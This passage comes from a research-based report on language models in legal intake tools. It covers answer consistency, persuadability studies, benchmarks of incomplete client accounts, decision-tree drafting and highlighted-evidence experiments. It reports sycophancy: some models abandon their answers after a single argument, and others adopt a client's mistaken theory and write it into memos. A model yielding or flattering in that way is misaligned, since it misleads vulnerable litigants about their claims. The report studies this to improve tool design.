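Perfect repeatability would also have a drawback, because it could hide how uncertain an answer was. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "unclear" 45%. If temperature 0 worked as intended, the website would print "yes" every time, and a developer who reran the question would see no sign of uncertainty. Sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature, or reading the probabilities, would reveal it.

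How many runs it takes is simple to work out. If each run independently gives the less common of two answers with probability *p*, then *n* runs all agree with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *p*ⁿ

When *p* is 10%, five runs all agree, and so fail to reveal the disagreement, 59% of the time. With twenty runs, this falls to 12%. If the runs disagree, a website could leave the question blank and ask the tenant.

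When *p* is zero, more runs don't help. Simpson and colleagues took the seven spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting wrong in March and ran each ten times. All 70 answers were wrong, so a majority vote would have been wrong in every case. Claude 3.5 was also consistent in the older appeals-court test, giving a unanimous answer on almost nine questions in ten, but only 53% of its answers agreed with the actual court. The judges had split on these cases, so there was little reason to expect a high score, but the consistency of the answers carried little information about how the court had ruled.

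### Rearranged and one-sided facts

Answers also vary with what the model reads. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far arguments sway a model acting as a legal decision tool. They took 15 split appeal decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had four "advocate" models write arguments for both sides. Twenty model configurations then acted as judge, each reading the facts and one argument per side. Because each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, each would win about half the time if the judge ignored advocacy. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of cases.

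A judge should be somewhat responsive to argument, and questions this hard have no agreed right answer to depart from. But the order of the arguments has no legal significance, and reversing it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

Suttle and Lillis also ran a one-sided version. Each model first decided the case from the facts alone, then received an argument for the opposite result, either in a new request or as a reply to its first decision. The table shows the results for five of the 20 configurations.

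| Model and setting | Gave its usual answer when it read no arguments | Changed the winner when the order was reversed | Changed sides after one argument, in a fresh request | Changed sides after one argument, in reply to its own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, large thinking budget | 97% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, large thinking budget | 92% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 93% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
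| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 94% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The Qwen3-32B row is the most useful for form designers because it shows a weakness that testing only for consistency would miss. The model is about as consistent as GPT-5.1 on repeated runs, but it changes its answer 93% of the time after one argument for the other side.

A guided interview is one-sided because the landlord isn't there. The arguments in this experiment were polished advocacy by GPT-5.1, and a tenant's 43 words put far less pressure on the model, so the percentages don't carry over. But the last column suggests that in review by chat, if the tenant objects to an inference and the model changes its answer, the change is weak evidence that her objection was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer five times as often when the argument came as a reply to its own decision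 as when a similar argument came in a fresh request.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a person telling their own story. Legal experts went through 461 Chinese and American court cases and separated what the client believed from what the court found. One model played the client and was given only the client's version. The model under test played the lawyer, interviewed the client for up to ten turns and wrote a legal memo. A panel of other models marked the results against the experts' criteria.

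GPT-5.5 did best of 26 models. It covered 84% of the relevant facts but met only 58% of the criteria for asking the right follow-up questions, and scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. The common failure was to accept the client's framing, ask questions that confirmed it and write it into the memo as law. But GPT-5.5 scored 0.934 on whether the conversation supported the memo's claims. Source highlighting would therefore have shown supporting text for nearly every claim, including those in which the model had adopted the client's mistaken theory.

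Zhang and colleagues replayed each case with a cooperative, a dependent, a withdrawn and an adversarial client, keeping the underlying facts the same. Models did worse with dependent clients, who defer to the lawyer, and withdrawn clients, who say little. These clients are also the least likely to challenge an answer on a review page.

Developers can build such tests for their own trees. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses instructions for rewriting a legal passage to make a wrong answer look plausible without stating it, for instance by changing a date or the scope of a provision. For the deposit claim, a developer might write ten accounts that mention the new address in different ways, only some involving writing, and check which produce a yes.

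### When the model changes

A website usually rents its model, and the model's owner can alter or withdraw it. Between March and April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61 to 67 correct answers out of 68 on the spacecraft cases, under the same name and with the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Chance could easily explain Sonnet's change, but it is harder to explain Opus's six repaired failures that way, because the earlier failures had persisted through 70 runs. Simpson and colleagues could not repeat their test of GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had retired it. Suttle and Lillis had to replace Gemini 3 Pro with its successor partway through their work.

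Total scores can hide how much models differ in their answers to individual questions. In the appeals-court test, the questions on which one model gave changing answers were only weakly correlated with those on which another did (0.12 to 0.18), and all three models gave changing answers on only 24 of the 500 questions. Two models with the same error rate may therefore make mistakes in different tenants' cases, and a helper who has learned where the old model goes wrong has to learn where the new one does.

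### Storing an answer at every node

If a tool keeps only the finished form, nobody can tell which answers a new model has changed. In *SemTree*, Gao, Ding and Sun (2026) propose a tree that records each step. Each node in the tree holds a question with written criteria for Yes, No and Unknown. A model answers one question at a time and returns a probability for each option, and the answer determines the next branch. If a rule has several independent clauses, any clause whose path ends in an unresolved node goes to a human. The reviewer can correct one node, copy in the words that justify the correction and rerun the tree. If the corrected path reaches a question the model never answered, the program requests that answer too.

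Gao and colleagues tested the design on ShARC, a collection of written rules with short scenarios about people asking about them. The possible results are Yes, No, Irrelevant and More, which means the system needs more information. In one example, the rule requires people new to tax credits to order a claim form, and the scenario includes only where the user lives. The tree recorded Unknown, with a probability of 0.94, for whether the scenario confirmed a required condition. It recorded Yes for whether the question was on the rule's topic, then Unknown for whether the scenario showed that the condition was not met. The result was More, the reply the tenant needed at question 4.

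On all 8,276 test cases, the tree was right 67.70% of the time, using an average of three questions per case. The same model was right 68.23% of the time when asked for the result in a single step, so producing a record of the steps lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. With either method, almost a third of the results were wrong in 2026, on a task that resembles eligibility screening. The model was Jev, a cheap "decision model" that returns probabilities without writing any text. A large model that reasons before answering might well do better.

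SemTree does not take its branches from a lawyer. A program chooses them by examining how the model answers a pool of questions on 5,243 training cases. At each node it picks the question *q* with the largest information gain:

IG(*q*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − Σₐ (|*S*ₐ| / |*S*|) *H*(*S*ₐ)

Here *S* is the set of cases that reach the node, *S*ₐ is the subset to which the model gives answer *a*, and *H* is entropy, which measures how mixed the correct results are within a set. A question has a high gain if its answers sort the cases into groups with nearly uniform results.

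The branches work badly with other models because they depend on how one model tends to answer. A tree that Gao and colleagues had fitted to an earlier model scored 47.87% when Jev answered its questions. The earlier model had answered yes to one question 199 times and never answered "unknown", while Jev answered yes 2,156 times and "unknown" 1,244 times on the same cases. A new tree, fitted to Jev's answers, scored 64.39%, and a round of extra questions aimed at its errors raised the score to 67.70%. That round corrected 975 results but made 701 correct ones wrong.

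A legal team can't refit a statute to a new model's answers. Article 1971 requires both frequent lateness and serious injury, whatever the model answers. The team can adjust the wording of each question, the criteria for "unknown" and the probability below which the tool consults the user. It can also use the stored answers to detect changes with little effort. If a new model answers yes to question 4 ten times as often as the old one did on the same accounts, someone should investigate before the public uses the new model.

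Smaller questions also seem to help. In a small test on 65 Chinese shopping listings, a rule banned claims that a product makes people taller, except claims about children's development. When Jev judged the whole rule at once, it wrongly flagged 24 listings. With separate questions for the claim and the exception, it wrongly flagged five, but missed three real violations that the single question had caught. Question 4 of the deposit claim also combines two facts. If it were split into "Did you give the landlord your new address?" and "Was that in writing?", nothing in the tenant's account would support an answer to the second question, so the natural answer would be "unknown".

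### Whether models use "unknown"

A model may not take the option even when it is offered. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with holdings, the legal points that a court decides in a case. Each item shows a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick the holding for which the court cites that case. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from elsewhere and made "none of these" the correct answer.

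Six ordinary text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, had the highest. Jev picked one in 30%, partly because it tended to answer "none" more often in general. It did so in 26.2% of the items where the right holding was on the list, compared with less than 8% for each of the generative models.

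The deposit claim, where the account settles five questions and leaves three open, gives a rough idea of what that trade would mean in a form. If the rates carry over, Jev would guess the answers to 0.9 of the three open questions on average, and Gemini to 1.1. The tenant would also get about 1.3 needless questions with Jev, against at most 0.4 with Gemini, or about four extra questions for each guess avoided. That is worthwhile for a fact that decides the whole claim, since the tenant can answer in seconds, but probably not for the spelling of a street. The calculation is only illustrative, because choosing among legal holdings differs from judging whether a story settles a fact.

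Demir also tried accepting an answer only when a generative model and a decision model agreed, and sending the rest to a person. This halved the wrong citations of the best generative model. A guided interview could use the same method and turn each disagreement into a targeted suggestion. The method works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. In one of Demir's examples, all six generative models chose the same wrong holding, so comparing two of them would not have caught the error, but three of the four decision models correctly answered "none".

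### Mistakes in the tree itself

Suppose question 4 of the deposit tree were missing two words and read, "Did you give the landlord your new address?" The tenant truthfully answers yes. Her sentence supports the answer, every model gives the same answer, and a careful reviewer finds nothing to correct, but she still files a claim she can't win. Checking the answers can't reveal an error in the question, and that error affects everyone who uses the tree.

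The risk grows when a model drafts the tree. In *From Text to Structure* (2023), Janatian, Westermann and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn 40 articles of the Civil Code of Quebec into trees for JusticeBot. Annotators with legal training rated 40% of the drafts correct and another 50% in need of slight adjustment. The model omitted a logical element of the law in 27.5% of the trees and invented one in 12.5%. On the articles the annotators found hard, only two of eight drafts were correct. GPT-4 also sometimes inferred that if a condition leads to a result, its absence rules the result out. A landlord who can't end a lease for late payment may have other grounds, so a tree with that error would falsely reassure a tenant.

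Human drafts had faults too. In a blind comparison, the annotators preferred the machine's tree for 15 of the articles and the human one for 16, with nine ties. In five cases, reading the machine's tree led them to notice a logical error in their own. A model's draft is therefore useful as a second opinion even when nobody would publish it unedited.

Real regulations are harder than single articles. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 95 decision models, which are sets of linked rules. The Dutch government runs them on a public website to tell people whether an activity, such as building a wind turbine, needs a permit. GPT-5.1 drafted its own versions from the legal text, and Graus ran them on prepared test scenarios. On average, the drafts gave the same result as the official models in 51% to 53% of scenarios. This performance is weaker than it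 first appears, because a coin toss would match half the results for the 45 decision models that only answer yes or no. Graus had switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, and a stronger set-up might well do better.

GPT-5.1's drafts were much more similar in structure to the official trees when it was told in advance which inputs and outputs the tree should have. But similar structure did not guarantee the same results, and some drafts that looked quite different behaved correctly. An expert who compares two diagrams by eye could therefore approve a bad tree or reject a good one.

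The people who write guided interviews can catch some errors earlier. Steenhuis and colleagues noticed that mistakes compound when a model builds an interview from a PDF form, because a wrong field label leads to a wrong question and then to a wrong series of screens. They recommend that the interview's author review the labels and definitions before they become final, then do the same for the questions and data types. In their test on name-change forms, the model matched only 28% of checkboxes to the text beside them, and a person may need a checkbox to claim a jury trial. The model also treated postcodes as numbers, which removes the leading zero from every Massachusetts postcode.

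Neither of those reviews tests the branching, which the tool left to human authors. Testing it requires running complete cases through the tree and comparing the results with what a lawyer expects, as Graus did with the Dutch scenarios. For the deposit tree, one case could be a tenant who gave her address aloud but never in writing. If she answers every question truthfully and the website still drafts a claim, the fault is in the tree.

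## Studies of what users write: omissions and mistakes in the input

Even with a sound tree and a model that reads perfectly, the form will be wrong if the tenant's account is wrong. Two variations on the deposit claim illustrate this. In both, she texted her new address to the landlord on 31 March, and a text counts as writing, so question 4 is not a problem.

In the first variation, she leaves out the landlord's April list of deductions at question 7 because she thinks he invented them. The website then drafts a claim for double the deposit, even though the landlord met his deadline. If she reads the question during review, she may remember the list, but she may also decide that a made-up list doesn't count and leave the answer unchanged.

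In the second, the heating failed in February and she paid $300 less rent that month, believing that tenants may do this without asking. If the law does not allow it, she still owes $300 and should be using the other form. But she paid something every month, so "I never missed a rent payment" seems true to her. The model answers no to question 8, and the website highlights that sentence. The answer agrees with the sentence and both agree with what she believes, so rereading them more carefully would probably just make her surer.

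A source highlight lets a user check whether an answer follows from her account, but it doesn't help when the account itself is wrong or incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their simulated consultations. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts experts had listed, and every claim in its memo had support in the conversation, yet the memo resolved none of the legal issues. The model had accepted the client's theory that wages were underpaid without first checking whether the bonus had any basis in a contract or company policy. Across all the cases, the experts marked 69% of the facts as disputed, meaning the client's belief was incomplete in law or in evidence. Published judgments come from disputes, so ordinary accounts probably contain fewer such facts.

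### What people leave out

The most precise count of omissions comes from the pilot study for *LexPilot*, a benchmark built from Chinese civil judgments. Eight law majors and eight undergraduates without legal training each wrote 50 requests for legal advice. For each request, they spent two minutes reading the plaintiff's claims and the facts of a real case, then described the dispute from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Legal experts had picked out two details in each case that the outcome depended on.

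The students without legal training included 68.1% of these details and the law majors 86.6%, in accounts of similar length. A fifth of the lay accounts (79 of 400) contained neither detail, compared with 6% of the law majors' accounts (24 of 400). Since even the law majors missed about 13% of the details, part of the lay students' shortfall is probably ordinary forgetting. The rest suggests that the lay students did not know which facts mattered. A real tenant should remember her own dispute better, though she may have reasons to leave out the awkward parts. The experts overlooked small errors in names and amounts, so these percentages measure omissions and give little information about false statements.

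People can also include the right fact but state it too unclearly for the reader to understand. *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022), by Toy-Cronin and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which laypeople and lawyers explained the same problem through a mock online court portal. The laypeople were worse at reporting legally relevant details, and were sometimes so unclear that they confused the reader. They were also confused about corporate responsibility, which in a deposit case might lead someone to claim against the building manager instead of the company that owns the flat. Retired judges rated some of the claims without knowing who had written them. Lay claims were worse overall, but some were very good, and some lawyers wrote claims too complex to be worth litigating.

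Judges see the same problems in real filings. *Assistance to Pro Se Litigants in U.S. District Courts* (Federal Judicial Center, 2011) reports answers from 61 chief judges about cases with self-represented ("pro se") litigants. Of these judges, 70% said that most or all such cases had filings that were unnecessary, illegible or impossible to understand, and 49% reported incomplete filings that often. These are impressions of federal cases, many of them brought by prisoners, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for a housing form. When the survey asked clerks' offices what most helped litigants outside prison, more than half of the measures they named were standard forms, instructions, handbooks and similar guidance.

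Small-claims courts relax their rules so that people can speak for themselves. O'Barr and Conley, in *Litigant Satisfaction Versus Legal Adequacy in Small Claims Court Narratives*, studied 55 trials in North Carolina and Colorado. Litigants had ample opportunity to tell their stories, but they told them much as people talk about trouble in everyday life, and often left out a critical part of a legally adequate claim. For *Lay Expectations of the Civil Justice System*, they interviewed plaintiffs who were filing their cases. Many profoundly misunderstood the powers of civil courts and what a plaintiff has to prove. Like the tenant's mistake about rent, these are false beliefs that people hold before they start typing.

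### How models treat an incomplete account

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, draw on much of this research to criticise how researchers test legal AI. They argue that most legal benchmarks present facts a lawyer has already selected and put in order, so the scores are an upper limit on what a self-represented litigant can expect. They added either typos or sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. Three small OpenAI models generally did worse on the altered questions, and their ranking changed. The models are now old, and the harshest setting, a typo in every second word, has more typos than most tenants would make. The altered questions also still contained all the facts. Missing facts are a harder problem because a model can't recover them by reading more carefully.

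*LexPilot* tested that problem by giving incomplete accounts from the pilot study to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Only 4% to 7% of the replies included an explicit warning that the information was inadequate. Between 34% and 41% went straight to predicting the verdict, and the rest gave general advice, often without discussing what the missing fact might change. In one case, a farmer and a neighbour had signed a document after the police mediated a quarrel over the neighbour's sheep. Days later, the neighbour took 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks. The account left out whether the document had given them to her, but Kimi-K2.5 replied that the farmer could "absolutely sue her" for the loss.

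Models do much better when they are told to look for gaps. For the benchmark itself, the researchers prepared a complete and an incomplete version of each of 432 cases, and told newer models to ask a question whenever a crucial fact was missing. Claude Opus 5 recognised 84% of the incomplete accounts, but also treated 39% of the complete ones as incomplete. The models and accounts differ from those in the pilot, so the results are not directly comparable, but a developer who wants a model to ask questions should explicitly tell it to. Models also had trouble finding the right question. Even when the instructions required a question, Claude Opus 5 failed to ask a useful one in two attempts in 26% of cases. The three strongest models did worst when the missing detail was an amount, such as how much somebody owed.

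The researchers also measured how much the questions helped predict the court's decision. Another model played the client and answered the questions from the case facts, and the model under test then predicted whether the court would support, partly support or dismiss each claim. The scores in the table are weighted kappas, where 1 means full agreement with the court and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than confusing either with "partly supported".

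| Model | Incomplete account, no questions | Model's own questions | Questions that recovered the missing facts | Questions that missed them | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.386 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.303 | 0.592 |

When the models asked their own questions, they closed between 26% and 40% of the gap between an incomplete and a complete account. For the next two columns, the researchers showed each model the key facts and had it write questions that would either uncover the missing facts or avoid them. Predictions were worse after questions that avoided the missing facts than after no questions, perhaps because an account looks complete after three rounds of answers, whatever the answers were about.

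Claude Opus 5's score also fell, from 0.518 to 0.450, when the simulated client made a mistake and corrected it in the next turn. It fell to 0.478 when the client was only vague at first. A guided interview can avoid some of this loss by storing one answer per question. If the tenant first says that she sent her address in writing and then remembers that she only said it aloud, the new answer should replace the old one, so that no model has to resolve two conflicting statements in a chat.

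A model can also fill a gap even after asking about it. Zhang and colleagues set up a dispute over a published photograph in which a withdrawn client gave short, evasive answers about whether the photograph was masked and where an online report had come from. Kimi-K2.6 treated the person as identifiable and the report as fabricated, which made the case stronger than the client's own account.

### Asking for the missing fact

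Human intake workers ask more questions when a client's account is sparse or strange. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, recall a client who swore that a voodoo doll was harming her. One of them, then a new attorney, kept asking questions and learned that a housemate was threatening the client with violence, and the client got a restraining order.

*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to automate such questioning. The user types a question and picks a location, which determines the applicable law. A small language model, trained on complete and incomplete questions derived from past cases, checks whether any information is missing. The system then predicts which facts are missing, using a network of facts and rules extracted from those cases. The developers trained it by hiding some of the facts in a case and having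 it predict them from the rest. A language model turns each predicted gap into a multiple-choice question. The cycle repeats until the system classifies the information as complete.

In a blind test, 100 users compared this system with GPT-4o and two commercial legal assistants. They rated its accuracy 4.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 to 3.8 for the others, and 90% preferred it. But people who need legal advice are poorly qualified to judge its accuracy, and the evaluation did not measure whether the system had found the right missing fact.

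A legal decision tree needs little of this machinery, because its author has already listed the facts that matter. If the model leaves question 4 blank, the website can ask the user that question, much as Nava's benefits assistant checks for missing information. Mistakes are harder to catch when a question already has an answer, such as the "no" about rent.

It proved difficult to put follow-up questions into plain words in FETCH, a tool that matches people's problems to categories of lawyer for the Oregon State Bar. Three low-cost models each draft questions, and a fourth merges the drafts and simplifies the language. Seven bar employees tried an early version and complained of unexplained abbreviations, such as SSDI (a disability benefit), and of questions that the applicant had already answered.

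Steenhuis and Harvey rewrote the models' instructions twice, first to favour simple words and then to add worked examples and a check for repeated questions. A model graded the questions for 416 descriptions and passed 83% at the start, 84% after the first rewrite and 90% after the second. An experienced attorney who compared 146 pairs slightly preferred the first rewrite to the second, by 79 to 64, but usually liked neither. A developer relying on the automatic grades would therefore have chosen the version the attorney liked less. The bar's staff were satisfied only after the much stronger GPT-5 replaced one of the cheap models, at a projected cost of $300 a year.

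To test whether the answers helped, the researchers prepared 200 scenarios, each with a hidden fact that should change the legal category. In one, a person has hurt their knee, and the hidden fact is that it happened while they were stocking shelves at work. FETCH generated a question that would reveal the hidden fact in 138 scenarios (69%), and with that fact it reached the expected category in 90 of them. The extra information corrected 18 wrong classifications and made four correct ones wrong. In some workplace-injury scenarios, the answer showed that the person was a contractor or off duty, but FETCH kept the old category. A fixed tree is safer in such cases because the answer itself selects the next branch.

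FETCH did much worse on domestic violence than its overall figure suggests. It asked a question that would bring out domestic violence in only two of 20 scenarios, but drew out the hidden fact in all 20 scenarios about drunk driving and driving licences. One of the domestic violence scenarios begins with a request for advice on separating from a partner, who turns out to have cut off the person's access to their bank account. Experts recommend screening for domestic violence in every family case, and Steenhuis and Harvey are considering explicit instructions to do so. A compulsory question is safer than relying on a model to notice hints of facts that people are reluctant to mention.

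### Where questions fail

The simulated client in *LexPilot* gave a correct and sufficient answer to 94% of direct questions in a validation test. Real users are less reliable. Steenhuis and Harvey cite a 2024 usability study of a family-court triage tool in which users struggled with legal terms and were unsure of the reason for certain questions.

The tenant with the $300 shortfall understands the question "Do you owe him rent?" but is wrong about the law, so she will answer no however many times the website asks. "Did you ever pay less than the full rent?" asks about a fact she knows. If she says yes, the website can ask which month and why, and the tree can apply the rule. Whoever writes the tree has to anticipate her mistake, because her account contains nothing the model could use to detect it.

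A question can also steer the user, like the confirming questions in Zhang and colleagues' simulated consultations. Multiple-choice options can have a similar effect when none of them is true. For example, "How did you send your new address: letter, email or text?" has no correct option for a tenant who gave it aloud. Yao and colleagues' system requires a choice for every question, so a form that works the same way would need "none of these" and "I'm not sure". Options that reveal which answer wins could also coach the user.

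If Claude Opus 5's error rate held for real tenants, nearly four in ten of those who had already told the whole story would be asked a needless question. Steenhuis and Harvey warn that irrelevant or repetitive questions may lead people to give up before they get a referral. Simulated clients never give up, so these experiments can't measure how many people would.

Users cannot remember some facts, however good the question is. One incomplete account in *LexPilot* was written from the point of view of a worker with 4,380 yuan in unpaid wages, who had signed an agreement but could not recall its terms. Asking again would produce a guess, so it is more useful to request a copy of the agreement. *PLawBench* (2026), which analysed 183 low-scoring replies in simulated legal consultations, reports that models frequently overlooked the need to corroborate key facts. Users who misunderstand what they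 have to prove may not volunteer the evidence either.

For the deposit claim, the website could ask for a screenshot of the text message, any letter the landlord sent after the move, and bank records of the rent. The letter would settle question 7. The bank records would show that February's payment was $300 short, but not whether the tenant was entitled to withhold the money. She needs the legal rule to determine that, so the website should display it beside question 8 before she confirms her answer.

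## Experiments with highlighted text and cited evidence

Showing a legal rule or a bank record beside an answer helps only if the person reads it and draws the right conclusion. Several experiments test how well people do this, some with legal documents. The most informative one uses the Default Assistant, Worledge and colleagues' tool for checking default judgments.

### Why Los Angeles default judgments need checking

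Debt buyers are companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so usually nobody points out mistakes in the claim. Court staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases each year. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, in files that average 55 pages.

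To find out how many mistakes courts miss, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt-buyer cases that had ended in default judgment. Three law students marked each case independently, and the majority view became the answer key. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, for example because the plaintiff had sued after the four-year time limit. In 10%, inconsistencies in the amounts should have led the court to reduce the award. In 32%, the plaintiff should have had to amend the papers first. The researchers estimate that Los Angeles alone may issue over a thousand erroneous judgments of this kind a year.

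### Quotes first, recommendation second

The Default Assistant converts the scanned files into text and divides them by page. For each part of a requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant, and GPT-4.1 picks out the relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary code then looks for each quote in the original file, discards any it can't find, and replaces the others with the file's exact wording. The model then writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining quotes. The user can click a citation to see the page, usually with the passage highlighted in blue.

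A model that writes its answer first can then select quotes to fit that answer. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier work in which finding the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims. The code also ensures that every quote exists, but it can't ensure that the quote proves the answer. In the deposit claim, "I told him where I live now" would pass the check because the tenant wrote those words.

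### How 66 law students performed

The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. One group saw the assistant's recommendations and citations, while the other had only the files and a checklist of requirements. If a student ran out of time, the website counted the unfinished requirements as satisfied.

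Across requirements, students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students working alone, a relative gain of 6.0%. They took 12.8 seconds less per requirement, or 25.9% faster. The table shows accuracy on each requirement and the reductions in errors and time.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Reduction in errors | Reduction in time |
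|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suit within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 57% | 30% |
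| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

Only the first three reductions in errors are statistically significant. Those three requirements make the reviewer search many pages for a particular fact. The assistant finds it quickly, and the reviewer can then confirm it at a glance. Checking the chain of ownership takes more reasoning after the reviewer has found the right pages, and the time saved there could be due to chance.

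The published figures also allow a rough count of each kind of error. On the five requirements that some cases failed, students working alone missed about 22 of 89 defects and raised about 128 false alarms, while students with the assistant missed about 14 and raised about 70. Nearly nine-tenths of the reduction in errors therefore came from rejecting fewer papers that were in order. This is a real benefit, but a false yes on a tenant's form is more like a missed defect than a false alarm. On the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 12 of 19 defects, one fewer than students without it. They were much better at spotting plaintiffs who requested too much, catching 17 of 18 instead of 11, though they also raised more false alarms.

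Students working alone rejected far more cases than the court does, perhaps because they had a checklist and more time. Worledge and colleagues suggest that this left fewer missed defects for the assistant to help them find. Busy court staff might therefore benefit more from the assistant. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

### When the assistant was wrong

Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but in the cases where it was wrong, they generally did somewhat worse than students who had never seen its advice. Worledge and colleagues count it as overreliance when a student accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unaided student had judged correctly. Overreliance occurred across requirements but affected only a few cases in each. The students gained more from the assistant's correct recommendations than they lost to its wrong ones.

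These results allow a rough first estimate of how often reviewers correct the assistant's errors (*c*) and overturn its correct answers (*f*). Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant was wrong 7.3% of the time and the students using it 6.3%. If the students corrected at least half of its errors, the errors they missed account for at most 3.6 of those 6.3 points. The rest must be correct recommendations that they overturned, so *f* is at least about 3%. Reviewers who caught most of the errors therefore improved on the assistant by only about one percentage point. On one requirement, the amount requested, they did worse than the assistant alone.

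The trial can't show how much of this was due to the highlighted quotes, because it compared the whole assistant with no assistant, and no group saw the recommendations without the citations. A student who accepted every recommendation would also have been more accurate than the average student working alone.

### Highlighting without a recommendation

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested highlighting separately. In early 2022, they had 206 students from nine American law schools each read three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answer questions about them, with the complaints and questions side by side on the screen. Some students also saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting in the text, some saw both and some neither.

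Students with no AI help took an average of 22 minutes. Those with highlighting alone took just under 16, or 30% less. The summary alone made no difference to the time taken. Students who had both were faster than those with neither but slower than those with highlighting alone, although the evidence that they were slower is weak. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups, but the test of equal accuracy could rule out only fairly large differences, of about seven percentage points or more. The students' opinions of the merits of each case did not shift either.

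The program in this experiment shaded each word according to how much it had influenced the model's summary. The researchers wrote their questions independently of the shading, so the highlighting was not evidence for an answer. Students with highlighting did no better on questions whose answers happened to be highlighted, so the shading does not seem to have helped by showing them where the answers were. Nielsen and colleagues could not establish why the highlighting saved time.

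The experiment also drew only from the 58 complaints, out of 100 available, whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged good enough to publish. It therefore shows that highlighting can speed up reading when the AI's work is sound, but not whether highlighting helps people catch mistakes.

The idea came from a small pilot at Thomson Reuters, described in *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021). Two experienced editors checked AI summaries of court cases. With the same kind of shading, their median time per case fell from 148 to 83 seconds. The pilot also tested highlighting only the sentences whose wording best matched the summary, which is closer to a source highlight on a form. These highlights barely changed the median time, which was 118 seconds with them and 120 without. The editors didn't trust that the highlighted passage was the right one, so they checked both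 the passage and the summary.

That extra checking may have been worthwhile, but the pilot did not measure accuracy. One editor saw light shading throughout a case and no mention of injuries, and felt confident that the model would have caught any. The shading could not justify that confidence, because a model can process a passage and still leave something important out of its summary.

### Evidence a reader can check

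A quote from the file might help a reviewer more than an account of the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their example is a program that says whether a maze has a way out. If it only answers yes, the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall. A faithful description of how the program searched the maze would be far less useful.

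Fok and Weld applied this idea to 29 results from earlier experiments, looking for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five results where the explanation allowed verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, showing the person the AI's answers and confidence scores without any explanation had the same effect. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the experiments' results were already known.

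Highlighted text can settle an answer or only show what influenced the model. A highlighted sentence from a reliable biography stating that Einstein was born in Ulm settles the question of his birthplace. But suppose a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, when the reviewer concludes further down that the film was terrible. Those highlights show what influenced the model, but they don't settle whether the review is positive. In the deposit claim, "paid a $1,200 deposit" settles question 2, while "I told him where I live now" explains the yes at question 4 without settling it.

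Verification can also work in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has an exit, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove there is none. A quote can likewise prove that a declaration contains the debtor's address, but no quote can prove that the address is missing from all 55 pages. The "no" at question 7 has the same problem.

Experiments with ordinary questions mostly support the distinction. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether participants also saw an explanation, links to sources, or both.

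| Shown with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
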